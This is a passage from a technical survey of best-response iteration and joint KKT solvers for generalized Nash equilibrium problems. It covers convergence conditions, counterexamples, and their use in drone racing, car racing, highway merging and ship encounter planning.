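The theorem for this version does not require convexity, but it guarantees less. Facchinei and colleagues prove that an accumulation point is an equilibrium if the run approaches it along the rounds in which the weight falls. Nie and colleagues restate the result for every accumulation point, which the original proof does not establish.

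Both theorems for non-convex problems require every update to find a global minimum. This is realistic when each player's decision is simple. In one telecommunications example from Facchinei and colleagues, each user chooses a single transmission rate, so a best response is the lowest point of a curve over an interval. For polynomial problems, Nie and colleagues use moment relaxations, a sequence of increasingly large convex problems whose optimal values rise towards the true minimum. A test on each solution can show that the relaxation has reached this minimum.

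The relaxations quickly become large. Unless the problem has special structure, a degree-four relaxation for a plan of eighty numbers, like those in the ALGAMES simulations, needs a matrix with 3,321 rows and almost two million unknowns. Solving a problem this large for every car in every round is hardly practical on a moving vehicle.

Trajectory planners mostly use local solvers instead, which return a stationary point. At (−2, 0), a local solver that starts from robot 1's current position returns that position unchanged for any proximal weight. The theorems no longer apply because robot 1 has not made a best response.

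P still cannot increase if the solver starts from the current plan and never accepts a worse one, but a run that settles may reach only a local equilibrium, or a stationary point that is not even a local equilibrium. If the solver starts from scratch each time, it may return a path on the other side of an obstacle that is worse than the current plan, which may increase P.

Minimising P directly does not avoid the problem. Facchinei and colleagues change Powell's game so that player 3 may not choose a number between −1 and 1. The point (1, 1, −1) is then stationary for P, whose value there is 1, so a standard solver may stop at it. But player 3 could switch to 1 and lower P to −3. (Some vehicle planners do minimise such a function, and the same caution applies to them.)

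Some recent work studies non-convex games in which every stationary point is an equilibrium. *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (2026) replaces convexity with an "n-sided PL (Polyak-Łojasiewicz) condition". In its usual form, a PL condition requires a cost to have a steep slope wherever it is well above its minimum. Such a cost has no local minima above the global minimum, so a player that follows the slope downhill moves toward a best response. A penalty for being close to another car usually breaks this condition, just as it breaks quasi-convexity.

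The theorems of Facchinei and colleagues still seem the most relevant to best-response iteration when cars must keep a minimum distance apart, but they require a common potential function, globally optimal best responses and lower semicontinuous feasible sets. On a narrow track, the feasible sets may not be lower semicontinuous, even if the planner meets the other two conditions.

### Choices in whole numbers

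When decisions are discrete, such as which lane to take or whether to go first, rounding can stop the iteration from converging even if the agents react weakly to each other. Suppose two players choose whole numbers x and y, with costs x²/2 − 0.6xy and y²/2 + 0.6xy. Their best responses are the whole numbers nearest to 0.6y and −0.6x. With real numbers, the error would shrink by 64% in each sequential round and the iteration would converge to (0, 0). With whole numbers and a start at y = 1, the first player chooses 1, the second answers with −1, the first moves to −1, the second returns to 1, and the cycle repeats. The players never reach (0, 0), although it is still an equilibrium.

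Sankaranarayanan calls such a set of recurring strategies a trap. He studies players with quadratic costs who choose points on a grid. The singular values of certain matrices play the role of the slopes, measuring how strongly the players react to each other. If all the singular values are below 1, the run either reaches an equilibrium or ends in a trap. If all are above 1, it diverges from every starting point except possibly a finite number. When players randomize over a trap's strategies with suitable probabilities, they are at an approximate equilibrium, and he bounds the error.

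A proximal term can block an improving move when a variable must be a whole number, because the variable cannot change by less than 1. Suppose a player is at 0 and its cost is (x − 0.6)². Moving to 1 would lower the cost by 0.2, so any fixed weight above 0.2 keeps the player at 0. Fabiani, Franci and colleagues (2022) therefore use a shrinking weight in *Proximal-like algorithms for equilibrium seeking in mixed-integer Nash equilibrium problems*. They prove that every accumulation point is an equilibrium if the game has a suitable common function and the players compute exact responses. A second version tolerates inexact responses and reaches an approximate equilibrium. Neither version allows constraints that couple the players.

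*Algorithms for generalized potential games with mixed-integer variables* (Sagratella, 2017) allows shared constraints. Sagratella points out that lower semicontinuity, which Facchinei and colleagues need, is a very strong assumption when some variables are whole numbers. In one example, player 1 chooses a real number x1 between 0 and 4, player 2 chooses a whole number x2, and each wants their own number to be large. Their shared constraint is that x1 must be at least x2 − 1/2 and at most x2. If x1 is exactly 1, player 2 can choose 1, but if x1 is 1.001, player 2 has no allowed choice.

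The same example has equilibria at (0, 0), (1, 1) and so on up to (4, 4). Both players would prefer (4, 4), but best-response iteration that starts at (0, 0) stays there, because player 1 cannot go above player 2 and player 2 cannot get a whole step ahead of player 1.

Sagratella's own method is designed to find an approximate equilibrium, at which no player can reduce its cost by more than a chosen amount ε, and it stops after a finite number of steps. This is easy to see when each move lowers P by exactly as much as it lowers the moving player's cost. If players move only when they can reduce their cost by more than ε, each move lowers P by more than ε, and P cannot fall forever. On the shared link, the sum of the costs is 1.25 at (0, 0) and at least 0.125 at any allowed pair, so with ε = 0.01 there can be at most 112 moves, though in practice there are one or two.

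The method uses a Gauss-Southwell scheme, which usually means that the player with the most to gain moves next, rather than players moving in a fixed order. Sagratella reports that it solves Powell's example without a proximal term. This makes sense because player 2 has by far the most to gain at Powell's starting point, and once it moves, all three numbers have the same sign. But finding the player with the most to gain requires computing every player's best response before each move.

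### Running out of allowed plans

All the results for generalized potential games assume shared constraints, partly because the iteration can otherwise stop when one player's move leaves another with no feasible response. In the example from Nie and colleagues, the starting plan (0, 1) satisfies both players' constraints. Player 1 then moves to 2, which its own constraints allow, but this leaves player 2 unable to satisfy x1 + x2² ≤ 1, a constraint that applies only to player 2.

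If the limit also applied to player 1, that player could not go above 0 while x2 is 1. Facchinei and colleagues prove that if the constraints are shared and the starting plan is allowed, every joint plan in a sequential run is allowed, even mid-round. A planner that runs out of time can therefore stop after any update and still have collision-free paths.

This protection holds only if the first joint plan satisfies the constraints and the players update one at a time. In dense traffic, it can be difficult to find a first plan that satisfies the constraints. Simultaneous updates can break the constraint, as they do on the shared link. The protection also covers only the planner's calculation, not what other drivers actually do.

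Player-specific constraints can also remove the equilibrium itself. In another example from Nie and colleagues, player 1 minimises x1 subject to x1 ≥ x2, and player 2 minimises x1x2 subject to x1² + x2² = 2. From (1, 1), with a small proximal weight of 0.001, sequential updates produce:

- (1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1), and then the same again

Player 1 always copies player 2's number, and player 2 always switches to the opposite sign. At an equilibrium the numbers would have to be equal, either both 1 or both −1, but then player 2 could lower its objective by 2 by switching. The game therefore has no equilibrium for a different order of moves or a better solver to find.

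Stronger damping hides this. With a proximal weight of 1, switching sign would lower player 2's objective by only 2 but add a proximal penalty of 4. Neither player moves from (1, 1), so the iteration passes a convergence test based on changes in the plans in the first round, even though the equilibrium gap at that point is 2.

Outside these special classes, researchers mostly judge best-response iteration by testing it. In *Multi-Agent Decentralized Network Interdiction Games*, Sreekumaran, Hota and colleagues (2015) study agents who each spend a budget on lengthening the links of a shared network to delay their own adversary. Their reformulation of the game has constraints that differ from agent to agent. They prove convergence when all the adversaries have the same starting point and destination, which gives the agents a common goal. If the adversaries have different routes and each link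 is either lengthened by a fixed amount or left alone, there may be no equilibrium without randomised choices. They nevertheless report encouraging results on several types of network. Nie and colleagues also find that the method often works on games that are not generalized potential games.

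## Best-response planners for vehicles

Even when best-response iteration converges, it leaves out blocking opponents, which is a large part of racing. *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024) describes the problem for cars that plan around a fixed forecast. When a faster car approaches from behind, the front car's planner predicts that it will continue straight at the same speed. The front car therefore moves aside to avoid a collision, when it could have held its line and made the faster car go around.

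Iterating best responses improves the forecast but still gives the front car no reason to block. In the drone race that Spica and colleagues study, drone 1's objective is to maximise s1 − s2, where s1 and s2 are the distances the two drones have covered along the track at the end of the plan. When drone 1 computes its best response, drone 2's plan is fixed, so s2 is a constant and drone 1 only maximises its own distance, s1.

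Drone 1's path affects how far drone 2 can get, because the collision constraint in drone 2's problem requires drone 2 to keep its distance. Drone 1 does not consider that constraint when it optimises. An earlier car-racing planner dealt with this by using a hand-designed reward for blocking in its cost function.

### Adding the opponent's multiplier

Spica and colleagues instead derive the reward from the opponent's multipliers, in a method known as sensitivity-enhanced iterative best response. Let θ1 be drone 1's plan, and let s2*(θ1) be the furthest that drone 2 can get when drone 1 follows that plan. Drone 1 then maximises:

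- s1(θ1) − α·s2*(θ1)

The weight α, which is zero or positive, sets how much drone 1 cares about holding drone 2 back. There is usually no formula for s2*, because each value is the result of a whole optimisation. The planner therefore approximates s2* by a straight line around the current plan. If the collision constraint is γ(θ1, θ2) ≤ 0 and μ2 is drone 2's multiplier on it, the slope of that line is:

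- −μ2 · ∂γ/∂θ1

The derivative measures how much a change in drone 1's plan tightens the constraint, and μ2 is the progress drone 2 loses per unit of tightening. For example, on the shared link at (0.7, 0.3), agent 2's multiplier is 0.4, so its cost rises at a rate of 0.4 as agent 1 takes more.

A round of the method has these steps:

1. Solve drone 2's problem with drone 1's plan fixed. Keep drone 2's new plan and its multiplier on the distance constraint at every time step.
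2. At each time step, find the direction from drone 1 to drone 2. Moving drone 1 a small distance d in that direction costs drone 2 about μ2·d of progress.
3. Add α times this loss, summed over the time steps, to drone 1's objective, and solve drone 1's problem with drone 2's plan fixed.
4. Use drone 1's new plan and multipliers to do the same for drone 2, and repeat.

Suppose the track is straight and drone 2 is behind and to the left of drone 1, in the direction (−0.6, 0.8), where the first number is distance along the track and the second is distance to the left. If the constraint is tight only at the last time step and αμ2 = 0.5, drone 1's objective rewards movement in the direction (1, 0) + 0.5·(−0.6, 0.8) = (0.7, 0.4). Drone 1 therefore flies about 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead and advances only 0.87 metres along the track for every metre it flies.

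When drone 2's constraint isn't tight, its multiplier is zero and the extra term disappears. The planner's objective then includes no benefit from starting to block an opponent whose predicted path passes at a comfortable distance, even if a small sideways move would obstruct that path.

### What the iteration settles on

Spica and colleagues prove that if the iteration converges and both drones have the same collision constraint, the result satisfies the KKT conditions of the original game. In drone 1's conditions, its own multiplier μ1 and the added term αμ2 multiply the same derivative, so together they act as a single multiplier, μ1 − αμ2. A multiplier cannot be negative, so the proof also requires μ1 ≥ αμ2 for drone 1 and μ2 ≥ αμ1 for drone 2. Spica and colleagues state this requirement in the appendix but not in the theorem, and add that a small enough α ensures it.

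The requirement can fail even on the shared link. Suppose the two agents become rivals, each with α = 1/2, and agent 2 starts at 0.55, slightly above its ideal amount. Agent 1 moves first, takes the remaining 0.45 and has a multiplier of 1.1. In plain IBR, agent 2 would drop to 1/2. With the extra term, it minimises (x2 − 1/2)² − 0.55·x2, which is lowest at 0.775. It therefore keeps all of its 0.55 to leave less for agent 1.

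The iteration stays at (0.45, 0.55), and the multipliers converge to 1.4 and 0.6. Agent 2's combined multiplier is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so this fixed point is not a GNE of the original game. A smaller α shrinks the range of such points but does not remove it. With α = 0.1, agent 2 can still keep any amount up to about 0.556.

The drone that flies 30 degrees off course is a similar case. If its path straight ahead is clear, its own multiplier is zero, which is less than αμ2. Given drone 2's plan, it would get further by flying straight, so its plan is not a best response in the original game. A fixed point can therefore be an equilibrium of that game only if blocking doesn't reduce the blocker's own progress. When it does, the planner is in effect solving a different game, in which each drone's objective also depends on how far the other gets. This game may well be closer to what a racer wants,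 but the theorem doesn't cover it.

As with plain IBR, the KKT conditions don't rule out a better path on the other side of the opponent, and there is no proof that the iteration converges.

### The drone races

Spica and colleagues ran 900 simulated races, with the same 150 pairs of starting positions for each of six match-ups. The faster drone had a top speed of 0.6 m/s and always started behind the slower one, which had a top speed of 0.5 m/s. The game planner raced against a pipeline planner, which assumed that the other drone would fly along the track at full speed, and a reactive collision-avoidance method that did not plan ahead. The reactive method lost every race, probably because it did not cut the corners.

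Against the pipeline planner, the game planner defended better than it attacked. As the slower drone, it kept its lead in the vast majority of races by moving sideways to block. As the faster drone, it overtook in only about 30% of races. It planned for an opponent that would also block, so it often took an unnecessarily wide path around a drone that was not blocking. None of the match-ups included plain IBR, so the races do not separate the effect of the sensitivity term from that of iterating.

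In a hardware test, two drones flew laps indoors and tracked each other with onboard cameras while both ran the game planner. The course was too small for overtaking, so the experiment tested whether the method works in real time but not whether it wins races.

Wang, Schwager and others then extended the approach to cars. *Game Theory in Formula 1* (2025) cites a 2019 game-theoretic planner for self-driving cars in competitive scenarios, a 2020 sensitivity-enhanced version for several drones in three dimensions, and a 2021 planner for competition among several cars.

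Computing time remains a problem on real drones. *Strategizing at Speed* (2026) reports races in which delays hampered a planner that solved the game during flight, and a faster learned approximation dominated the tournament.

### Right-of-way rules as constraints

Racing rules can also force an opponent to make room. Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing*, build such rules into the game and do without the sensitivity term. They call the overtaking car the attacker and the car in front the defender. With the settings in their simulations, the rules are:

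- The attacker gains the right of way once it is within two car lengths of the defender along the track and more than half a car width to one side.
- The defender must then leave one and a half car widths free on that side, or whatever was free at that moment if it was less.
- The attacker is responsible for avoiding a collision throughout the manoeuvre.

These constraints are player-specific. The duty to leave room appears only in the defender's problem, and the collision constraint appears only in the attacker's.

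The duty to leave room switches on and off with the cars' positions, and solvers that follow slopes cannot handle such jumps. Prignoli and colleagues therefore use binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the cars are 2 metres wide, so that the defender owes 3 metres, and let D be the defender's distance from the left limit of the track. The duty to leave room on the left becomes:

- 3 − D ≤ 3(1 − δ)

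If δ = 1, D must be at least 3. If δ = 0, D only has to be at least 0, which is true everywhere on the track. Other inequalities set δ to the right value. Let a be 1 when the attacker is close enough and b be 1 when it is on the left. Then δ must be 1 exactly when both are 1, which three linear inequalities ensure:

- δ ≤ a
- δ ≤ b
- a + b ≤ δ + 1

The rule also needs memory, because the side and the available room depend on where the cars were when the attacker closed the gap. The defender's model stores both cars' positions at that moment and keeps them until the gap opens again.

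The attacker's collision constraint is similar. The attacker must be far enough ahead, behind, to the left or to the right, so the constraint uses four binary variables at each time step, and at least one of them must be 1. This lets the solver compare passing on the left with passing on the right, but the result is only a local optimum because the cars' dynamics are nonlinear.

### Why only the attacker avoids collisions

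A real defender also wants to avoid a crash, but Prignoli and colleagues argue that giving it a collision constraint would be redundant. Any joint plan that satisfies the attacker's constraint is already free of collisions. A constraint on the defender would also allow equilibria in which the attacker exploits the defender's caution and forces it off the racing line.

For example, suppose each car's cost is the square of its distance from the racing line, at lateral position 0, and the cars must be at least 2 metres apart. If both cars carry the constraint, there are equilibria with the defender anywhere from 0 to 2 metres off the line. At the extreme, the attacker is on the racing line and the defender is 2 metres to the side. If only the attacker carries the constraint, the defender stays at 0 and the attacker has to go around it, at 2 or −2. As in Braouezec and Kiani's example, sharing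 the constraint adds equilibria.

The guarantees for shared constraints no longer apply when responsibility is assigned this way. The attacker may run out of allowed plans, and there may be no equilibrium. Prignoli and colleagues say that whether an equilibrium exists depends critically on how the rules are designed, and they do not prove that one exists under their rules.

The attacker's planner runs ordinary best-response iteration between the attacker and a model of the defender, starting from the solution of the previous planning step. If the attacker's current plan brings it within two car lengths on the left, the modelled defender leaves room there, which the attacker can use in its next best response. Each best response treats the defender's plan as fixed, so the attacker gets that close because it is faster, not to trigger the rule.

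### One hundred simulated overtakes

Prignoli and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on the Modena racetrack layout, with plans covering one second. In each of 100 runs, the attacker started at a random point on the racing line with the defender a fixed distance ahead. An overtaking attempt began when the attacker came within two car lengths of the defender. It succeeded if the attacker got two car lengths ahead and failed if the gap opened again.

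The planner that accounted for the rules succeeded in 96% of the runs, compared with 29% for a baseline that did not. The two differed most where the racing line crosses from one side of the track to the other. There, the baseline predicted that the defender would follow the line across and close the gap, so the attacker abandoned the attempt. The planner that used the rules correctly predicted that the defender would have to leave room.

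The difference is far too large to be chance, but the test favoured the attacker. It had higher acceleration limits than the defender, and the defender always obeyed the rules. However, the simulation gave the defender the attacker's planned path for the next full second, which a real defender would have to guess, while the attacker observed only the defender's current state. Prignoli and colleagues leave computational demands and real-world experiments to future work.

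It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from solving a game. Without the rules, the modelled defender has no reason to react to the attacker, so the baseline amounts to a fixed forecast. A simpler planner whose fixed forecast included the duty to leave room might have done nearly as well, but the test had no such planner.

### Assigned roles on water and at crossings

Ships have long had rules of this kind. According to *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026), the international collision regulations (COLREGs) give each vessel in a risky encounter one of two roles. A give-way vessel must visibly change course, and a stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed. Either may depart from these rules to avoid immediate danger. The stand-on vessel therefore has more duties than Prignoli and colleagues' defender, which has no collision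 constraint. The regulations cover only pairs of vessels, so a planner for encounters among three or more must extend them.

*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports no collisions or rule violations in twenty encounters between two real vessels, ten head-on and ten crossing. In a head-on encounter, each vessel planned to do half of the avoiding and predicted that the other would do the same. In a crossing encounter, the give-way vessel planned to do most of the avoiding and predicted that the other would keep its course. Both vessels replanned ten times a second. These encounters are better evidence than a simulation, though each involved only two vessels.

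*Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares a simulated crossing with and without a priority road. When one road has priority, its vehicles cross first at close to their target speeds. Otherwise, the crossing order depends on which vehicles are ahead.

*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) compares a game between equal players with one between a leader and a follower. In the leader-follower version, the leader goes through a short list of accelerations, computes the follower's best response to each, and picks the acceleration with the best result for itself. This accounts for the follower's full reaction, which the sensitivity term only approximates linearly. This search is practical here because each car chooses a single acceleration for the next 1.5 seconds.

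In simulation, two equal players starting from rest both yielded, which avoided a collision but did not settle who should cross first. With assigned roles, the leader crossed and the follower yielded. A leader could still yield if the follower had a head start and the collision penalty became large enough. Kataria and colleagues also ran the controllers on one-tenth-scale cars and stress that moving from simulation to hardware requires accounting for sensing and position errors.

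*Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) studies overloaded airspace sectors and uses a rule to restrict which best-response updates an agent may make.

### Merging onto a highway

Käfer and colleagues use best-response iteration for highway driving. Each vehicle's cost depends only on its own speed, lane, acceleration and lane changes, so vehicles have no incentive to block each other. They affect each other only through shared constraints, which require a minimum distance within a lane and forbid two side-by-side vehicles from swapping lanes. The sum of the costs can therefore serve as the potential function of a generalized potential game.

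The main contribution is a way to compute each best response without committing in advance to one side of an obstacle. Suppose a lane is 200 metres long, other vehicles are at 60 and 100 metres at some time step, and the required distance is 15 metres. The safe stretches are then 0 to 45, 75 to 85 and 115 to 200 metres. Each stretch becomes a node in a graph. An edge connects two nodes at successive time steps if the vehicle might get from one to the other by staying in its lane or moving one lane over.

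A path through this graph determines the discrete choices, such as whether to merge ahead of another vehicle or behind it. The exact position within each stretch, the speed and the acceleration can still vary within their limits. The best response is the path that minimizes the vehicle's objective function.

Finding the optimal path can take too long, so the planner solves an easier convex problem in which a vehicle may be split between several paths. If the solution uses only one path, it is a global best response, which local solvers cannot guarantee. Käfer and colleagues observed very little splitting in their simulations but have no proof that this holds in general.

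They also state a theorem for inexact best responses. If every update is within ε of the lowest possible cost, then in the long run no vehicle should be able to gain more than ε by changing its plan. But the proof limits only what a vehicle can gain on its turn, not what the other vehicles could gain at the end of the round.

Powell's three-player example meets the theorem's conditions with exact best responses (ε = 0), but at the end of every round one player can still lower its cost by about 5. The theorem is therefore too strong as stated. The planner's stopping test uses only the total cost, so it would not detect such a case either.

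In the main simulation, two vehicles merged from an ending lane into a three-lane highway with four other vehicles. The iteration met its stopping test after two rounds, and all six vehicles reached their target lanes safely. The plan covered about nine seconds of driving but took 297 seconds to compute on a laptop, or roughly 25 seconds per best response. In 100 further simulations with four vehicles and random starting positions and preferences, the total cost fell in every round, as the theory predicts for a potential game. This does not show that the final plans were equilibria. One program planned for all the vehicles, so the simulations did not test how a vehicle would respond to a driver who behaved differently from the model.

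### Choosing among ready-made paths

A planner can save time by not computing new trajectories during the iteration. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a fixed set of candidate paths for each vehicle. A learned predictor supplies the candidates for the other vehicles, and a rule-based generator supplies those for the planner's own car. In every round, the planner multiplies each path's weight by e^(cR), where the reward R is higher for progress and comfort and lower for paths that come close to the likely paths of others. This is a softened best response because it shifts weight towards the better paths without dropping the rest.

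The factor c is the planner's confidence that the other driver is reacting as the game predicts. If two paths differ in reward by 1 in each round, three rounds change the ratio of their weights by a factor of 20 when c = 1, but by a factor of only 1.35 when c = 0.1. So when c is low, the planner stays close to the predictor's original forecast. The planner updates c by comparing how well the game's forecast and the predictor's forecast fit the other vehicle's observed motion.

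Distelzweig and colleagues report an 11% improvement over earlier planners on the lane-change scenarios of interPlan, a benchmark for interactive driving. Their planner only penalizes collisions in its reward, so it lacks the hard constraint that defines a GNEP.

Planners that keep the hard constraint have run on real cars, but with solvers other than iterative best response. Naidja and colleagues tested an autonomous Renault Zoé against a human driver at a four-way junction without traffic lights, on a closed track near Versailles. Their planner searched randomly for a joint plan with a small equilibrium gap, which took less than 50 milliseconds. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) solved all the cars' equilibrium conditions together in a four-car race on hardware, typically in under 130 milliseconds per plan.

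## Solving all agents' conditions at once

The main alternative to best-response iteration is to combine all agents' KKT conditions into one system and solve for every plan and multiplier together. No agent goes first, so the update order cannot affect the result.

On the shared link of capacity 1, suppose that the link is full and that both agents have the same multiplier λ. The conditions are then three equations in three unknowns:

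- 2x1 − 2 + λ = 0
- 2x2 − 1 + λ = 0
- x1 + x2 − 1 = 0

Newton's method starts from a guess and computes the residuals, which measure how far each equation is from holding. It then uses the Jacobian to find the change in the unknowns that would make every residual zero if the equations were linear. If x1, x2 and λ all start at 0, the residuals are −2, −1 and −1, and the step adds 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2. These equations are linear, so one step reaches the variational equilibrium (3/4, 1/4).

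With separate multipliers, the repeated capacity equation makes the Jacobian singular, so infinitely many steps solve the linearized system. Requiring equal multipliers removes one unknown and the repeated equation. The remaining Jacobian has determinant −4, so the step is unique. Any fixed positive ratio between the multipliers also makes the step unique. If agent 2's multiplier is c times agent 1's, the determinant is −2(1 + c), which is never zero for positive c. *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria* (2022) uses such fixed ratios to characterise normalized equilibria.

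Some solvers keep separate multipliers anyway, including the one in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*. The paper's proof of fast local convergence assumes a nonsingular Jacobian, but this assumption fails when a collision constraint between two cars is tight, for the same reason as on the link. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the close encounters where the solver is most useful, although the solver did run in a four-car race.

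### From the link to trajectories

For vehicles, the solver needs the current positions and speeds, a model of how each car moves, each car's cost function, the constraints and an initial guess. Most recent solvers use multiple shooting, which treats the future positions and speeds as unknowns alongside the controls and adds the equations of motion to the system. The system then has more unknowns, but each equation of motion involves only two successive time steps, so most entries of the Jacobian are zero and the software can skip them.

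For example, if eight merging cars each have five state variables and two controls over 20 time steps, their trajectories contain 1,120 unknowns. The equations of motion add 800 multipliers. One distance constraint for each pair of cars at each step adds another 560, or 1,120 if the two cars in a pair have separate multipliers. The solver returns a trajectory for every car and a value for every multiplier.

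The solver must also find which constraints are tight. An active-set method starts with a guess, treats those constraints as equations, and updates the guess as it runs. A complementarity solver works directly with the rule that a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint is tight. *Newton Methods in Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2024) writes all the players' conditions, including this rule, as one "generalized equation".

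An interior-point method softens the rule. It requires the multiplier times the unused capacity to equal a small positive number τ, and then shrinks τ towards zero. On the link, the solutions approach the equilibrium from inside the capacity limit:

| τ | λ | x1 | x2 | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.585 | 0.707 | 0.207 | 0.085 |
| 0.005 | 0.510 | 0.745 | 0.245 | 0.010 |
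| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The standard complementarity solver is PATH. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) notes that PATH was not designed for real-time use and cannot supply solutions at a high rate, which is one reason roboticists have written their own solvers.

### ALGAMES and DG-SQP

ALGAMES handles constraints with an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a penalty with an estimate of the multiplier. If the link is over capacity by c, each agent's cost gains the term λc + ρc²/2, where ρ is a penalty weight. The solver finds a point where all the agents' slopes are zero, raises λ by ρc, and repeats. With ρ = 1 and λ = 0 at the start, the total on the link is 1.25 after the first round, then 1.125, then 1.0625. With the penalty alone, it would stay at 1.25. Because raising λ reduces the remaining excess, ρ does not have to become extremely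 large.

In 2019, Le Cleac'h and colleagues reported that ALGAMES solved a three-car merge three times faster than a leading method of the time. Zhu and Borrelli later reported that ALGAMES appears to have trouble converging in car racing, where the dynamics are more complex, and *Context-Triggered Contingency Games* notes that it scales poorly with the number of players.

Zhu and Borrelli's solver, DG-SQP, uses sequential quadratic programming. In each iteration it linearizes the constraints and solves one convex quadratic problem for all the agents. It assumes equal multipliers, smooth costs and constraints, and a solution at which each agent's cost curves upward in every direction that the tight constraints allow.

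A quadratic problem needs a symmetric matrix of second derivatives, but in a game the matrix may not be symmetric because each row comes from a different agent's cost. For example, if two agents have the costs x1² + x1x2 and x2² − x1x2, with an equilibrium at (0, 0), the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2). DG-SQP keeps only the symmetric part, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), then removes any negative curvature and adds a small stabilising term.

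A true Newton step from (1, 1) reaches (0, 0), but the symmetric version reaches (−0.5, 0.5), and each further step halves the remaining distance to (0, 0). In this example, the symmetric step is the same as a round of simultaneous best responses, so it can also diverge. If the interaction terms were three times as large, every full step would increase the error by half. Half steps would restore convergence, but each would leave about 90% of the error.

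Zhu and Borrelli prove that DG-SQP converges locally at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each iteration, if the approximate matrix is close enough to the true one. When agents' aims are strongly opposed, a better initial guess does not bring the two matrices closer together, so the theorem gives little assurance of convergence in such games.

The solver therefore also adjusts the length of its steps. It measures progress by how far the KKT conditions are from holding, rather than by the agents' total cost, because a point with a lower total cost may be further from an equilibrium. It allows this measure to rise for a few iterations, and returns to a stored point if this does not lead to an improvement. In simulated head-to-head races, DG-SQP succeeded about as often as PATH when both used an exact description of the cars' positions along the track,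 and significantly more often when both used an approximate one. However, *Context-Triggered Contingency Games* describes DG-SQP as too slow for real-time use.

### Linear-quadratic approximations and penalties

Iterative linear-quadratic game methods start from a trial trajectory and approximate the dynamics as linear and the costs as quadratic around it. They solve this approximate game backwards from the last time step, instead of solving one large system for the whole horizon. They then simulate the resulting rules forwards to get a new trajectory, and repeat the process. Unlike an open-loop plan, the final rules react to the cars' positions.

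The standard version has no hard constraints, so collision avoidance has to go into the costs. Zhu and Borrelli object that a car's cost then mixes performance with constraint violations, which makes the game harder to interpret. Later versions handle constraints, but Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*, consider the ones with hard collision constraints too slow for real-time control.

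Facchinei and Kanzow (2009), in *Penalty Methods for the Solution of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, remove the coupling constraints and, like Krawczyk's umpire, charge players for violations. This leaves an ordinary Nash game. The penalties can enforce the constraints exactly, but on the link a charge of 0.3 per unit of excess is too low, and the agents take 0.85 and 0.35, for a total of 1.2.

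The method then doubles a player's charge if the player is violating a constraint and the slope of its cost is more than a set fraction, such as 0.9, of the slope of its penalty. At (0.85, 0.35) both slopes are 0.3 for each agent, so both charges rise to 0.6. The equilibria of the new game are all the pairs from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), which all satisfy the capacity limit. Unlike solvers that require equal multipliers, this method can therefore end at a GNE that is not variational.

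Facchinei and Kanzow prove that if the charges stop rising, every accumulation point of the run is a GNE. If a player's charge grows forever and the run stays bounded, there is an accumulation point at which one of these holds for that player:

- It cannot satisfy its constraints, given the others' strategies.
- Its constraints are too irregular for the usual KKT conditions.
- It is already at a best response.

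The theorem also covers player-specific constraints, but each player's problem must be convex. The penalty has a kink where the violation begins, so the resulting Nash game is harder to solve than a smooth one.

### When a KKT point is not an equilibrium

In non-convex problems, a joint solver can find plans that satisfy every KKT condition but are not even locally best. The conditions require each agent's cost to be flat in the directions its constraints allow, and a cost is also flat at a maximum.

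Suppose a car is directly behind an obstacle and chooses its lateral position y, with cost (y² − 1)². The best positions are 1 metre to either side, where the slope of the cost is zero. The slope is also zero at y = 0, where the car drives straight at the obstacle and the cost is at a local maximum. From y = 0.3, Newton's method moves to about −0.07 and then converges to 0. It divides the slope by the curvature, and because the curvature is negative here, the step goes uphill. In a full trajectory, the same point may be a minimum with respect to speed and a maximum with respect to lateral position, which makes it a saddle point.

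Zhang and Tsiotras's solver, Constrained Potential Surgery, changes the curvature before each step:

1. It forms the matrix of second derivatives, with each agent's rows taken from that agent's own cost and constraints.
2. It splits the matrix into a symmetric part S and a skew-symmetric part A. In the example with rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2), S has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).
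3. It factorises S as LDLᵀ, where L is triangular and D is diagonal. D has as many negative entries as S has negative eigenvalues.
4. It makes the negative entries of D positive, adds A back and solves for the step.

For the car behind the obstacle, this reverses the step, so the solver moves from 0.3 to about 0.67 and then converges to 1. The factorisation takes about n³/3 operations for a matrix with n rows, while calculating all the eigenvalues takes about 9n³.

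The correction cannot remove every saddle. Suppose two agents have the costs −x1²/2 + a·x1x2 and −x2²/2 − a·x1x2. At (0, 0), each agent's cost is at a maximum, so the agent could lower it by moving either way. With small steps, the corrected solver moves away from (0, 0) if a is below 1 and spirals into it if a is above 1. Zhang and Tsiotras's theorem gives the same threshold for this game, and they compare the effect to rotating mechanical systems, where rotational forces can stabilise an otherwise unstable position.

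The correction can also drive the solver away from an equilibrium. In Sankaranarayanan's game with costs x² − 4xy and y² − 4xy, each player's cost curves upward in that player's own variable, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium. But the joint matrix has negative curvature in the direction where x and y increase together. The correction reverses the sign of that curvature, so the solver moves away from (0, 0), as best-response iteration does.

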